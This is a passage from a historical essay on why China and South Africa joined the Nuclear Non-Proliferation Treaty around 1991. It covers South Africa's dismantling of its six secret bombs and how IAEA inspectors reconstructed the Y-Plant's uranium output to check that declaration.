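China also had practical reasons to join. Its nuclear industry hoped to buy American reactors, and the United States would not put the 1985 trade agreement into effect unless China joined the treaty. Some Chinese analysts argued that the treaty would help keep Japan and Taiwan from acquiring the bomb.

None of this explains why China acted in August 1991. In his later dissertation, Medeiros treated these considerations as background and identified the immediate cause as the leadership's wish to end the isolation that followed the killings of 1989. The choice of Japan as the audience is strong evidence for this. Japan provided about 70 per cent of China's development aid and had suspended much of it in 1989, and one of the main items on Kaifu's agenda was pressing China on arms sales and nuclear proliferation. During the visit the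 two sides discussed about $6 billion for economic and agricultural projects, and Li Peng declared that relations had returned to normal.

Nanthasakulkarn also explains the accession by China's wish to repair its image as a major power, but attributes the damage to other causes. These include the nuclear deals with Iran, Pakistan and Algeria, foreign talk of a "China threat", the modernisation of China's own arsenal, and France's announcement. The two accounts are compatible, since a government trying to look respectable after 1989 had good reason to worry about a secret reactor. But concern for image could explain almost any cooperative act by a criticised government, and most of the support for that explanation here comes from the timing of Kaifu's visit.

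The French announcement meant that China could soon be the only recognised nuclear power, and the only permanent member of the Security Council, outside the treaty. Medeiros argues that this hastened a decision China was already moving towards, and rejects the common view that it was decisive. China's presence at Geneva in 1990 supports his argument. It is harder to tell how much the announcement hastened the decision. France had considered waiting until 1994, and without Mitterrand's announcement China might have waited too.

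Bartholomew's visit and the votes in Congress suggest that American pressure also played a part. Medeiros finds that such pressure brought "limited results" in this period, but he is referring to Chinese exports, not to the decision to join the treaty. The House vote came a month before the announcement, and Beijing badly wanted to keep its tariff status. However, Chinese leaders gave the news to Japan rather than to Washington, and the accusations about Iran in October may even have delayed approval. The pressure probably gave a leadership already inclined to join another reason to do so.

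Zhan (2022), in *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)*, offers a more flattering explanation. In this account, China had sided with the Third World against the nuclear monopoly, and its rising status after the Cold War then made arms control an important platform for dealing with the other major powers. This is a fair description of the 1990s, but it fits 1991 less well, because China's standing in the West was then unusually low. Still, status and isolation may both have mattered, since a government could feel shut out and still believe that it belonged among the major powers. In July 1991 China met in Paris with the other four permanent members of the Security Council to discuss limits on arms sales to the Middle East, and Sha recalls a feeling that a big country ought to show willingness.

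### After entry

Joining the treaty bound China not to help other countries get nuclear weapons and to require safeguards on its nuclear exports. The treaty does not list the goods that need safeguards, require members to pass export laws or set penalties, and China interpreted both duties narrowly.

The treaty supported China's position in its disputes with Washington over Iran. Iran was a member in good standing, the IAEA inspected the plants concerned, and Article IV guarantees access to peaceful nuclear technology. The United States still asked China to stop all nuclear trade with Iran because it was convinced that Iran wanted a bomb. In 1995 Qian answered that no international law prohibited such cooperation. China had cancelled the sale of a 20-megawatt reactor to Iran in autumn 1992, officially for technical reasons. But it did so just before a close vote in Congress on its tariff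 status, and American officials reported that it would feel free to go ahead if Congress imposed conditions.

China's dealings with Pakistan were harder to defend. In late 1995 a subsidiary of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation sold 5,000 ring magnets to the laboratory at Kahuta, the main source of highly enriched uranium for Pakistan's weapons. Such magnets are used in the bearings of gas centrifuges, and the manufacturer had made these to order. The sale became public in early February 1996. That month the Foreign Ministry spoke of normal peaceful nuclear cooperation between the two countries. On 26 March a ministry official said that China had never sold Pakistan any nuclear technology or equipment, according to the Wisconsin Project's *China*, a collection of official statements. In April the corporation admitted the sale but maintained that the magnets were too crude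 for centrifuges and that no government office had approved the deal.

A 1994 American law required sanctions against any country that "wilfully" helped another to obtain unsafeguarded nuclear material for weapons. The heaviest penalty would have cancelled about $10 billion in government loan guarantees for American companies doing business in China. For about three months the State Department held up new loans as though sanctions were already in force. Chinese diplomats argued that the Zangger Committee's list did not name the magnets, and that China was not a member of the committee anyway. The committee is a group of supplier states that works out which goods should trigger safeguards under the treaty.

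The two governments settled the matter in May. Washington accepted that there was no evidence China's central government had knowingly helped Pakistan, and imposed no sanctions. On 11 May China declared that it did not assist nuclear facilities outside safeguards. The public statement did not mention magnets, but Chinese officials privately assured the Americans that it covered them. A senior American official admitted he could not promise that the two sides meant the same thing by "assistance".

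The affair also showed how little control Beijing had over its companies. China's export rules were unpublished, carried no penalties and did not cover dual-use goods, which have both civilian and nuclear uses. The agency in charge of safeguards was subordinate to the corporation that sold the equipment. The same people often ran both and carried a business card for each.

China replaced this system in 1997. In May the State Council, China's cabinet, circulated an order banning cooperation with uninspected plants, including exchanges of staff and technical information. Public regulations issued on 10 September introduced export licences, gave the Foreign Ministry a formal role in reviewing them, set criminal and civil penalties, and adopted the same control list as the main Western suppliers. In October China joined the Zangger Committee, its first multilateral export-control body, and in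 June 1998 it issued rules on dual-use goods.

The United States had asked for most of this before it would bring the 1985 trade agreement into force. It also wanted China to end its nuclear trade with Iran. At a summit in Washington in October 1997, President Jiang Zemin agreed to start no new nuclear projects in Iran and to drop the planned sale of two power reactors and a uranium conversion plant. Medeiros concludes from his interviews that Jiang gave way mainly because he wanted the summit to improve relations with Washington. By then the Chinese nuclear industry had largely lost interest in American reactors.

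### A standard to argue over

Membership alone seems to have changed China's exports very little in the first four years. The larger changes came in 1996 and 1997, when Washington was holding back loans and offering an agreement. Both measures came from US laws and policies, and the treaty has no equivalent.

Joining the treaty did change what China could argue. In 1991 it could answer complaints about Algeria by pointing out that it had signed the contract before it had any inspection obligations. In 1996 it had to accept that it had a duty and could dispute only the extent of that duty. Medeiros reports that the 1996 affair convinced Chinese officials that their unpublished rules were not enough to meet the country's international commitments. The new rules seem to have had some effect by early 1998, when the United States quietly raised a planned sale to Iran of chemicals with nuclear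 uses, and Chinese officials investigated and cancelled it.

Membership also gave China a say in the treaty's future, and Sha's account of 1995 suggests that the government came close to backing only a fixed-term extension. He had worked for years towards an indefinite extension, but arrived in New York to find that Beijing had switched to supporting only another twenty-five years. Opponents of indefinite extension argued that it would let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons for ever. Sha replied that most of its sponsors were developing nations friendly to China, and that a fixed term would encourage governments to start preparing their own bombs for the day it ended. The government then returned to supporting indefinite extension. Sha says he had told no one this before, so the story rests on his word, and it flatters him. Even so, his second argument differs greatly from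 Beijing's view in the 1960s that a few more nuclear states would have advantages.

China now holds others to the treaty's standards. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs accused an unnamed country of abandoning international agreements in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), China's national report to the other members. On its own exports, China has gone about as far as the treaty's wording requires. Its 1997 rules prohibit help to any uninspected plant but, unlike French rules since 1991, do not require a buyer to open all its plants to inspection. Pakistan therefore remained a customer, and in September 2010 it told the IAEA's members that China would build two more power reactors in Pakistan, both under safeguards.

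## South Africa: giving up its weapons in order to join

South Africa joined the NPT a month before China announced it would join, and it gave up far more than China or France. Its government had secretly built six nuclear bombs. Because it had never exploded one, it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so it took the bombs apart first. No other country has built its own nuclear arsenal and then destroyed all of it.

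The same government was also negotiating an end to apartheid, the system of racial separation by which the white minority kept power. Foreign governments had punished South Africa over both apartheid and its nuclear programme, and its leaders came to believe that they could not settle one dispute without settling the other.

### Six bombs and a plan for revealing them

The programme grew out of uranium mining. South Africa exported uranium and hoped to earn more by enriching it first. In the late 1960s scientists at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, developed their own enrichment process. Prime Minister John Vorster told parliament about it in July 1970, stressed its peaceful uses and offered to accept safeguards on certain conditions. Construction of a pilot plant, the Y-Plant, began the next year, according to Stumpf (1995), who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation.

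Officials first justified nuclear explosives as a tool for mining and construction. The minister of mines approved preliminary research in 1971, and in 1974 Vorster approved the development of an explosive and a test site. Sources disagree about when the purpose became military. Stumpf maintains that the programme was officially peaceful until about 1977. President F. W. de Klerk dated the decision to build a deterrent to 1974. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* cites an American intelligence report that dates the start of a weapons programme to 1973. Both purposes required much the same device, so the government could switch from one to the other with little change to the work.

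By 1975 the government felt surrounded. Portugal had withdrawn from Angola and Mozambique, which had separated South Africa from hostile governments further north. South African troops entered the civil war in Angola with secret American encouragement, but Congress then cut off American support, and Cuba sent soldiers to help the other side. *1989 in South(ern) Africa* (van Wyk and Möser, 2019) describes a March 1975 defence memorandum warning that South Africa could not rule out a nuclear attack. The bombs were of little use against the most serious challenge to white rule, which came from the black majority inside the country.

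In July 1977 Soviet satellites photographed a test site in the Kalahari Desert, where engineers had dug two deep shafts. Moscow alerted Washington, and the American ambassador warned Pretoria that any further step towards a bomb would have the most serious consequences for relations. France threatened to stop supplying fuel for the Koeberg nuclear power station. The foreign minister, Pik Botha, denied everything until the Americans showed him photographs. Vorster then cancelled a planned test of a device that had no highly enriched uranium core, and his government promised that it did not intend to develop nuclear explosives.

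South Africa continued its weapons programme in secret. André Buys, an engineer who later led nuclear strategy planning, explained the choice to build rather than stop: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a chapter on foreign pressure against South Africa, takes its title from his words. In 1979 the government gave the work to Armscor, the state arms company.

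According to Stumpf, the government had approved a three-stage strategy in April 1978. While it faced no grave threat, it would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons. If Soviet-backed forces threatened its territory, it would tell the United States or another major power in confidence that it had them, and ask for help. If no help came, it would announce the weapons or explode one underground. P. W. Botha, who became prime minister in 1978 and president in 1984, expected this to work: "Once we set this thing off, the Yanks will come running." The government never went beyond the first stage.

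Stumpf insists that the government never meant to use the bombs in battle, because it knew that massive retaliation would follow. According to *White Elephants* (Babbage, 2004), Buys described a later version of the plan that went further. If an underground test failed to bring help, South Africa would explode a bomb over the ocean 1,000 kilometres to the south, and finally threaten to use one on the battlefield. Buys also said that his group worked out the first proper strategy in 1983 and 1984, and that the government approved it only in 1986 or 1987. If he is right, South Africa started building bombs before it had settled how to use them.

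The bombs were gun-type weapons, which fire one piece of highly enriched uranium into another to start the chain reaction. The design is simple enough that engineers can trust it without a test. In December 1982 Armscor finished the first bomb that an aircraft could deliver. It then built fewer than one a year, as fast as the Y-Plant could supply the uranium. The government completed six of the seven it wanted, which it considered the minimum for testing and for a credible deterrent afterwards. Stumpf puts the total cost at less than 680 million rand, or about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate.

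### What staying out cost

The United States stopped supplying fuel for Safari-1, a research reactor it had sold to South Africa, in the mid-1970s. It then kept South Africa's advance payment until 1981. In 1978 Congress barred nuclear exports to countries that stayed outside the NPT or refused full-scope safeguards. The state electricity company, Eskom, had sent uranium to the United States for enrichment, and because of the law Washington would not let Eskom ship it to France to be made into fuel for Koeberg. Washington still charged for the enrichment. Eskom could not sell the uranium until 1984, when it took a substantial loss.

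These sanctions affected two sites that the IAEA already inspected, which South African officials especially resented. The sanctions also encouraged uranium enrichment, the activity Washington most wanted to stop. The Y-Plant enriched uranium for Safari-1's fuel as well as for bombs, and South Africa built a second, larger plant to supply Koeberg. Stumpf believes that the United States lost what little influence it had over the programme by cutting off the fuel. He was hardly a neutral judge, but the sequence of events supports him, since South Africa decided to produce a deterrent after the cut-off and the Kalahari crisis.

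South Africa also lost its seat on the IAEA's board of governors, which it had held since 1957 as the African country with the most advanced nuclear technology. In June 1977 the board gave the seat to Egypt. Two years later the agency's General Conference, meeting in India, refused to let the South African delegation take part. Stumpf points out that India suffered no such penalty after exploding a nuclear device in 1974. The contrast shows that the dispute was largely about apartheid. The board had justified its 1977 resolution by arguing that a white minority government could not represent Africa.

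Joining the treaty would therefore not have ended the punishment. In 1986 Pik Botha showed some willingness to join with reservations, but the American ambassador for nuclear affairs, Richard Kennedy, told him that relief from the wider sanctions would depend on political reform. That year Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Ronald Reagan's veto. The act combined sanctions over apartheid with a ban on nuclear trade until South Africa joined the NPT. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* attributes Pretoria's long refusal mainly to this combination of demands. But the government also saw a military benefit in staying out. Pik Botha told Reagan in May 1981 that joining would end speculation about a South African bomb, and he considered that speculation a valuable psychological deterrent. A promise of relief would probably not have persuaded South Africa to join while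 P. W. Botha wanted the weapons.

In the mid-1980s South African officials talked to the IAEA about inspecting the larger enrichment plant, but a secret cabinet committee had decided to stall. The talks collapsed in February 1987, and the agency's board of governors then voted 22 to 12 to recommend suspending South Africa. When the General Conference met in September, NZPA-Reuter's *Clash over S.A. at atomic agency talks* described a Nigerian-led campaign for suspension, which the Soviet Union supported and the United States opposed.

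P. W. Botha headed off the vote by announcing that he was prepared to negotiate on joining the treaty. The next day both superpowers cited his statement as a reason to wait. The threat of expulsion had led Botha to offer talks, but he did not yet intend to disarm.

### The opening of talks

In July 1988 South Africa asked to discuss joining the treaty with its three depositaries, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. They met in Vienna on 12 August. Hansard's *HC Deb 26 October 1988 vol 139 c216W* (1988) records that the depositaries urged South Africa to join and accept full-scope safeguards. The British government also told parliament that it had always opposed suspending South Africa from the IAEA, because it wanted technical agencies to stay open to every country.

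The diplomats then challenged the weapons programme from within. *A Balanced Approach to the NPT*, a Department of Foreign Affairs paper dated 1 September 1988, replied to Armscor and the Atomic Energy Corporation, which still favoured nuclear weapons. Van Wyk and Möser think that Pik Botha or his most senior official wrote it, since nobody else in the department sat on the secret committee.

The paper rejected each possible reason for keeping the bomb. Using it would bring an immediate international response that could destroy the government, and fallout would harm the whole subcontinent. The bomb had not deterred attacks by the African National Congress (ANC), the banned liberation movement, or prevented sanctions, and it had made South Africa more isolated. The department even suggested that admitting to the weapons, as the strategy required in a crisis, might provoke the superpowers into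 a pre-emptive attack. The department lost the argument for the moment, and Armscor went on building the weapons.

Meanwhile the war to the north was ending. By 1987 South African forces and their Angolan allies had fought Angolan government and Cuban troops to a standstill around the town of Cuito Cuanavale. After talks that began in March 1988, South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed a settlement in New York on 22 December. It provided for the independence of Namibia, which South Africa had ruled since the First World War, and the withdrawal of 50,000 Cuban troops from Angola.

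The settlement removed the threat that the government had cited to justify the bomb, strengthened Pik Botha's department, which had negotiated the agreement, and led to a smaller defence budget. But South Africa still built another bomb as late as 1989, while Armscor completed a new laboratory for more advanced weapons. In January 1989 the CIA judged that the government had withstood four years of exceptional pressure and that no change was imminent.

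### De Klerk's decision

That same month P. W. Botha had a stroke. De Klerk replaced him as party leader in February and as president in September. De Klerk had a reputation as a conservative. He had known about the bombs for years because, as minister of mines, he had belonged to the secret committee that planned them. He later said he had always had moral misgivings, but he seems to have done nothing about them at the time.

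Stumpf recalls that in September 1989 de Klerk told a few ministers and officials that he would lead South Africa back to international respect by turning it into a full democracy, releasing Mandela, dismantling the arsenal and joining the NPT. He then asked an expert committee how to carry this out. Stumpf has also said that the officials never debated whether to disarm, only how.

South Africa still had to choose how to join. NonPro Archive's *South Africa and Nuclear Proliferation* (2023), a summary of papers on the subject, lists three options: ending the weapons programme, declaring South Africa a nuclear-weapon state, or keeping a covert programme. The treaty's 1967 cutoff ruled out the declaration. Joining while hiding the bombs would have breached the treaty from the first day. South Africa would also have had to account to inspectors for the uranium from its enrichment plants, so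 hiding the bombs would have meant hiding the material inside them or explaining why the Y-Plant had produced so little in more than ten years.

South Africa chose to give up its weapons but conceal that they had ever existed. Richard Carter's *Main Points Arising from Luncheon on 14 November 1989* (1989), a Foreign Affairs official's summary, records how officials of the Atomic Energy Corporation explained the plan. They worried that inspectors would find traces of uranium enriched to 95 per cent in the Y-Plant even after three years of cleaning. They proposed to admit having produced weapons-grade uranium, turn the bomb cores back into gas and destroy some of the records. Carter noted, "Manufacture of weapons however need never be admitted." The officials expected the work to take twelve to eighteen months.

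De Klerk approved disarmament in principle that month. At a cabinet retreat in early December, ministers heard that oil was short and that debt repayments and sanctions were dragging down the economy. De Klerk told them that the government could hold out for another ten or fifteen years, but only under sanctions, sabotage and terror, and that it was better to negotiate before it had to give way. Later that month, officials learned from a meeting with the depositaries that South Africa could expect little in return for joining the treaty while apartheid remained.

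The Y-Plant closed on 1 February 1990. The next day de Klerk told parliament that he would legalise the ANC, release Mandela and negotiate a democratic constitution. On 26 February he signed the Republic of South Africa's *Dismantling of Nuclear Weapons* (1990), the order to begin dismantling the bombs.

### Sixteen months before joining

South Africa did not join for another sixteen months, partly because of domestic politics. White conservatives already regarded de Klerk's reforms as a betrayal, and joining a treaty that the government had rejected for two decades could have looked like another surrender. Möser (2024), in *South African Movement towards NPT Signature, 1990–1991*, describes how diplomats revised their approach so that de Klerk could present joining as worthwhile to his opponents.

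Their solution was to get neighbouring states that were still outside the treaty, including Angola, Mozambique, Zambia and Zimbabwe, to join too, which they hoped would create a zone free of nuclear weapons in southern Africa. These countries had no nuclear weapons to give up, but their membership would allow de Klerk to claim a diplomatic victory. MacKinnon's (2025) review, *Robin E. Möser. Disarming Apartheid*, considers the book's most significant discovery to be that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to press the neighbours to join. By withholding its own accession, which it had already decided on, Pretoria got the superpowers to lobby on its behalf.

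President George H. W. Bush wrote to de Klerk about accession on 24 July 1990. De Klerk replied on 31 August, expressing South Africa's commitment to disarmament and raising the possibility of declaring the country a nuclear-weapon-free zone (*Letter from South African President De Klerk to President Bush*, 1990). In September he visited the White House, where he complained that American sanctions were still in force. Bush answered that the Anti-Apartheid Act set five conditions for lifting them, all concerning apartheid and political freedoms, and that South Africa had not yet met them all.

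Some South African officials had hoped for more in exchange. Niel Barnard, the head of the intelligence service, remembered that in 1989 and 1990 he and others drew up a "wish list" of things Western governments should grant in return for accession. South Africa never gave the list to Washington or London. Large demands might have led those governments to ask what exactly South Africa was giving up.

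The timetable for dismantling the bombs explains the date of accession better than the diplomacy does. De Klerk had ordered that the bombs be dismantled before South Africa joined the treaty. Dismantling began with the first bomb in July 1990 and was essentially complete by the end of June 1991, when the government announced that it would join. Angola had still not committed to signing and did not join until 1996, so the demand about neighbouring states cannot have been a firm condition. It may have been useful mainly as a public reason for a delay that the government needed anyway.

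Pik Botha signed the accession document in Pretoria on 8 July, and South Africa became a party on 10 July. Bush lifted the sanctions under the Anti-Apartheid Act the same day. South Africa had met the act's political conditions only in June, and the two decisions coincided partly because de Klerk had pursued nuclear disarmament and political reform at the same time. In September 1991 South African delegates returned to the IAEA's General Conference for the first time in twelve years.

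### Why disclosure waited until 1993

When South Africa joined, Pik Botha acknowledged only that it could have developed a bomb and had produced weapons-grade uranium. Officials had considered announcing the past programme then but decided against it. Their legal argument was that the treaty binds a state only from the day it joins and does not require it to disclose weapons it has already destroyed. The government did have to declare all its nuclear material, and it declared the uranium from the bombs without mentioning what it had been used for.

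Stumpf later blamed the timing on Iraq. The Gulf War had just ended and inspectors were uncovering Iraq's secret programme, so newspapers would have called South Africa another Iraq, even though Iraq had broken the treaty as a member and South Africa had built its bombs before joining. Another nuclear official, Nic von Wielligh, recalled a fear that foreigners would come and blow up the country's enrichment equipment. These worries may well have been real in 1991, but they cannot explain the original decision, because officials were already planning to deny the weapons in November 1989, nine months before Iraq invaded Kuwait. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* gives a better explanation for the 1989 plan. It argues that the government feared further punishment if it volunteered evidence against itself.

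The government found it harder to stay silent about its weapons programme because the ANC and the American government both suspected it of hiding bomb parts or enriched uranium. The ANC demanded a full account, and press reports repeated the suspicions, threatening the nuclear industry's hopes of exporting its products. On 24 March 1993, President de Klerk finally told parliament that South Africa had built six bombs and destroyed them (de Klerk, 1993, *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*). He said he wanted to remove all doubt about the government's intentions, and he opened the former weapons sites and their records to the IAEA, whose inspectors then checked his account.

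The disclosure may have been incomplete. De Klerk declared that South Africa had never obtained nuclear weapons materials from another country. Babbage mentions the transcript of a secret trial in 1988, which says South Africa had acquired thirty grams of Israeli tritium for use in bombs. Tritium is a form of hydrogen that can increase the power of a nuclear explosion.

### Why Pretoria gave up the bomb

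De Klerk said in 1993 that South Africa had given up its weapons because the threat had gone. He cited the ceasefire in Angola, the departure of Cuban troops, Namibian independence and the end of the Cold War, and concluded that the deterrent had become superfluous and an obstacle to better relations abroad. Stumpf agrees, and argues more generally that outside pressure can help only up to a point, and that a country will give up its weapons when the regional danger that led to them has passed.

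The dates support this account only in part. The settlement of December 1988 came before the decision, but South Africa built another bomb the following year. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, after de Klerk had already told his officials what he wanted. Babbage adds that the arsenal was cheap and secret, so the government could have kept it even after it was no longer needed. De Klerk's comment to Möser in 2017 is more convincing than his speech. He recalled that the new situation "robbed those who might have been against my decision" of arguments for keeping the bomb. The end of the war thus made disarmament easier to defend, but the decision still depended on a leader who wanted it.

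There is strong evidence that de Klerk wanted to end South Africa's isolation, including Stumpf's account of the September 1989 meeting, de Klerk's remarks at the cabinet retreat and his decision to pursue political reform and disarmament together. Stumpf's account is a participant's recollection, though, and may be influenced by how well the policy turned out. Babbage objects that ending apartheid would have been enough to win foreign acceptance. This is probably true of the general sanctions, since none of Bush's five conditions concerned the treaty. But lifting the American ban on nuclear trade did depend on accession, and so, in practice, did South Africa's place at the IAEA. The country had an expensive nuclear industry that wanted customers and foreign technology.

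Neither the end of the war nor the wish for acceptance required the government to burn the blueprints. Babbage therefore argues that the government acted mainly to keep the bomb from a future ANC government. By destroying the weapons and joining the treaty, de Klerk would bind his successors. The idea comes from the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, who found that new democracies often join human-rights treaties to restrain later governments.

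The documents partly support Babbage. According to van Wyk and Möser, Carter's note of November 1989 records that the Atomic Energy Corporation wanted to join the treaty quickly in case the ANC came to power. Barnard said years later that an important reason to dismantle the bombs was his worry about the ANC inheriting them, because Mandela was close to the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi. In 1993, Parliament also made it a crime for South Africans to help develop nuclear weapons.

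Nobody has found evidence that this fear moved de Klerk. Stumpf denied that it did. He thought the president wanted to avoid complicating an already difficult transfer of power, and he did not believe that the ANC would act irresponsibly. According to MacKinnon, Möser's book accepts that white security officials might have had such worries but finds no evidence in the archives or interviews that these led to disarmament. This goes too far if it means that the documents don't mention the fear, because the article Möser wrote with van Wyk cites both Carter's note and Barnard.

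The uranium is another problem for Babbage's argument. South Africa kept a few hundred kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for new bombs, and the ANC government inherited it in 1994. Foreign inspections made the material much harder to misuse, but a government that mainly feared an ANC bomb would have had good reason to sell it abroad before handing over power. The treaty alone would have bound the ANC only loosely, since any member can leave on three months' notice. As it turned out, the new government became one of the treaty's champions and helped secure its indefinite extension in 1995.

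Möser gives the diplomats more credit. The talks with the depositaries and the Foreign Affairs paper of September 1988 both came before de Klerk's presidency. Pik Botha, the foreign minister, said he had urged P. W. Botha, and later de Klerk, to give up the bomb. De Klerk confirmed that Pik Botha advised him to release Mandela, dismantle the weapons and join the treaty, almost exactly what Stumpf heard de Klerk announce in September 1989. The diplomats had prepared the policy but could not get P. W. Botha to accept it. The officials in the 1988 talks may have been working towards accession while he was using the talks to buy time.

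Helen Purkitt and Stephen Burgess argue that American pressure was decisive, claiming that Washington feared an ANC bomb and threatened to treat South Africa as a hostile nation if it did not disarm. Babbage notes that much of the evidence for this comes from one South African academic, Renfrew Christie. Their account also fits poorly with the timing. Hansard's *HC Deb 05 December 1989 vol 163 cc142-3W* (1989) records that Britain had held no talks with South Africa on joining the treaty since September, the period when de Klerk made up his mind. The CIA had not expected a change, and *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* describes Washington as surprised by its speed.

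Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, tested several of these explanations against dozens of interviews with people involved in the programme. He found partial support for security, the influence of the nuclear establishment, and foreign pressure combined with a government's sensitivity to it. The timing of the main decisions fitted the security explanation, but the threat had been remote and the bomb of limited use against it. Secrecy had given the nuclear establishment influence, but politicians made the crucial decisions to build and destroy the weapons. Purkitt and Burgess (2002), in *South Africa's Nuclear Decisions*, criticised him for neglecting political psychology, meaning the leaders' outlook.

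Liberman did not consider the case a decisive test, because the rival theories predict much the same events. The regional war, P. W. Botha's presidency and the Cold War all ended within about a year of one another, so the dates alone cannot separate their effects. But Armscor completed a bomb in 1989, which shows that peace in Angola was not enough to end the program while Botha remained in office.

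## How inspectors checked that South Africa's weapons were gone

When South Africa joined the NPT, the IAEA had to check the country's list of nuclear material. The list included a large stock of highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA had no explanation of what the stock had been for.

Any state that joins late with a nuclear industry creates a similar problem. Inspectors can weigh and sample whatever the state declares to check that its list is correct, but they also need to know whether the list is complete. A country that has never enriched uranium has little to leave off, but South Africa had run an enrichment plant for about fifteen years without inspection, and the uranium for one of its bombs would fill about three litres. The inspectors had to estimate how much enriched uranium the plant had ever made and compare that with the stock in the vault.

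The agency had little practice at this. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an American government laboratory's transcript of former inspectors' recollections, the team's leader, Demetrius Perricos, says the agency began to consider whether declarations were complete only after its experiences in Iraq and North Korea. In September 1991, four days after South Africa signed its safeguards agreement, the agency's General Conference called for a check on the completeness of its declaration.

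### From the closed plant to the admission

South Africa stopped making highly enriched uranium in November 1989 and closed the Y-Plant the following February. A committee chaired by Stumpf then spent several months writing safety and security procedures, and dismantling of the first bomb began in July 1990. President de Klerk appointed W. L. Mouton, a retired professor of nuclear physics, to audit the process and check that every gram of nuclear material was accounted for.

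Armscor melted the uranium from the bombs and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation at Pelindaba between March and September 1991. The shipments travelled at night, according to an account by the American physicist David Albright quoted on the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website. Soldiers guarded the road at first, but Armscor withdrew them after they attracted attention and a local resident demanded to know what was going on. Workers then removed walls from the uranium workshop and broke up its concrete floor. An Armscor official said they wanted the room clean enough to plausibly deny that the programme had existed.

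The last of the uranium reached Pelindaba on 6 September, eight weeks after South Africa joined the treaty. The late arrival made little difference to the inspections, because the safeguards agreement came into force on 16 September and the first inventory covered what South Africa held on 30 September. South Africa submitted that inventory on 30 October, and inspectors arrived in November.

Many of the bombs' other parts and most of the secret papers still existed. Workers began destroying many of the parts in 1992. On 17 March 1993, De Klerk ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents, and they had finished by 23 March. The next day he told parliament about the bombs. South Africa had a good reason to destroy the bomb designs, but it could have let the inspectors see the papers first.

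### Inspecting without an explanation

Before the admission, the inspectors concentrated on uranium. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports that the Atomic Energy Corporation first offered them only the Y-Plant's operating records. The team did not think this was enough, and the corporation agreed to add the plant's accounts, its electricity consumption since 1980, the records of its second enrichment plant and a history of its imports. Safeguards agreements require a state to keep such records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s.

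In September 1992 the agency reported that it found "no evidence" that the declared inventory was incomplete. It also reported "apparent discrepancies" at both enrichment plants, where the amount of uranium-235 going in did not match the amount coming out.

The team had also visited two sites connected with the bombs, a disused laboratory at Pelindaba and a corrugated-iron shed in the Kalahari Desert. The inspectors were told that the air force used the shed for storage and as a workshop, and they found no evidence that anyone had tested nuclear explosives there. In fact, the shed stood over one of the two test shafts, and Stumpf later confirmed that South Africa had built it in 1987.

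Three members of the team published an account in 1995 (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, *Nuclear verification in South Africa*). They recalled that South African officials readily arranged access to the two sites but claimed not to know exactly what had happened there. The treaty allowed South Africa to keep quiet about its old weapons, but claiming ignorance went further. It is hard to reconcile with de Klerk's claim in 1993 that South Africa had followed a policy of transparency since joining the treaty.

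South Africa probably did not fool the inspectors for long. Perricos says the uranium stock was much larger than the Safari-1 research reactor could have needed, and that the agency would have had to raise the matter if de Klerk had not. On the day of de Klerk's speech, two members of the team were at Pelindaba asking about the discrepancies.

### Why the uranium did not add up

One way to work out how much enriched uranium a plant has made is to compare what went in with what came out. Natural uranium contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235. An enrichment plant separates it into a small amount of richer product and a large amount of poorer waste. Apart from losses inside the plant, all the uranium-235 that went in must end up in the product or the waste.

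If the product is 90 per cent uranium-235 and the waste contains 0.30 per cent, each kilogram of product takes (90 − 0.30) ÷ (0.711 − 0.30), or about 218 kilograms of natural uranium. That uranium contains about 1.55 kilograms of uranium-235, of which 0.90 goes into the product and 0.65 into the waste. If the waste actually contained 0.32 per cent, it would hold about 0.70 kilograms, leaving enough for only 0.95 kilograms of product. An error of 0.02 percentage points in the waste figure therefore changes the calculated amount of product by about 5 per cent.

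The Nuclear Weapon Archive estimates that inspectors found about 400 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, and that the cores of the six bombs and the unfinished seventh weighed a total of 390 kilograms, or about 56 kilograms each. An error of 5 per cent in 400 kilograms is 20 kilograms, a little over a third of one core. That is too little for a bomb of the type South Africa had built, but enough for an implosion bomb, which uses explosives to compress the uranium and needs much less of it. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, calculated that 12.5 kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for an implosion bomb, a design South Africa had been studying.

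The real error was much larger. South African officials estimated that the Y-Plant's waste contained 0.456 per cent uranium-235 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.071. The plant had produced about 370 tonnes of waste, and 0.071 per cent of that is about 263 kilograms of uranium-235. Two standard deviations, the usual margin for 95 per cent confidence, is 526 kilograms, enough for about ten South African bombs.

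The plant's managers had measured the waste poorly because they thought it had almost no value. Its uranium-235 content varied between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent over the years. Workers had poured it into the storage cylinders in layers without mixing it, so a single sample from a cylinder could be misleading.

The discrepancy was smaller than the margin of error, which the Atomic Energy Corporation publicly put at more than five times the discrepancy. From this, Cochran inferred that about 88 to 105 kilograms of uranium-235 were unaccounted for, roughly enough for two bombs. South African officials maintained that the missing uranium was in the waste. Cochran objected that a more careful measurement could widen the gap as easily as close it, and that only South Africa knew whether it had hidden any uranium. This was a fair objection to relying on the uranium balance alone, but Cochran had only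 published figures, not the plant's operating records.

### Rebuilding fifteen years of production

The inspectors used those records to estimate how much the Y-Plant could have produced. Its output depended mainly on how many separating units were running, for how long, and what went into them. Thousands of sheets recorded this daily, along with the flow and composition of the feed, product and waste. Rich Hooper, who led this part of the work, told PNNL that the waste made it impossible to rely on a uranium-235 balance. The team recreated the plant's operations with hand calculators.

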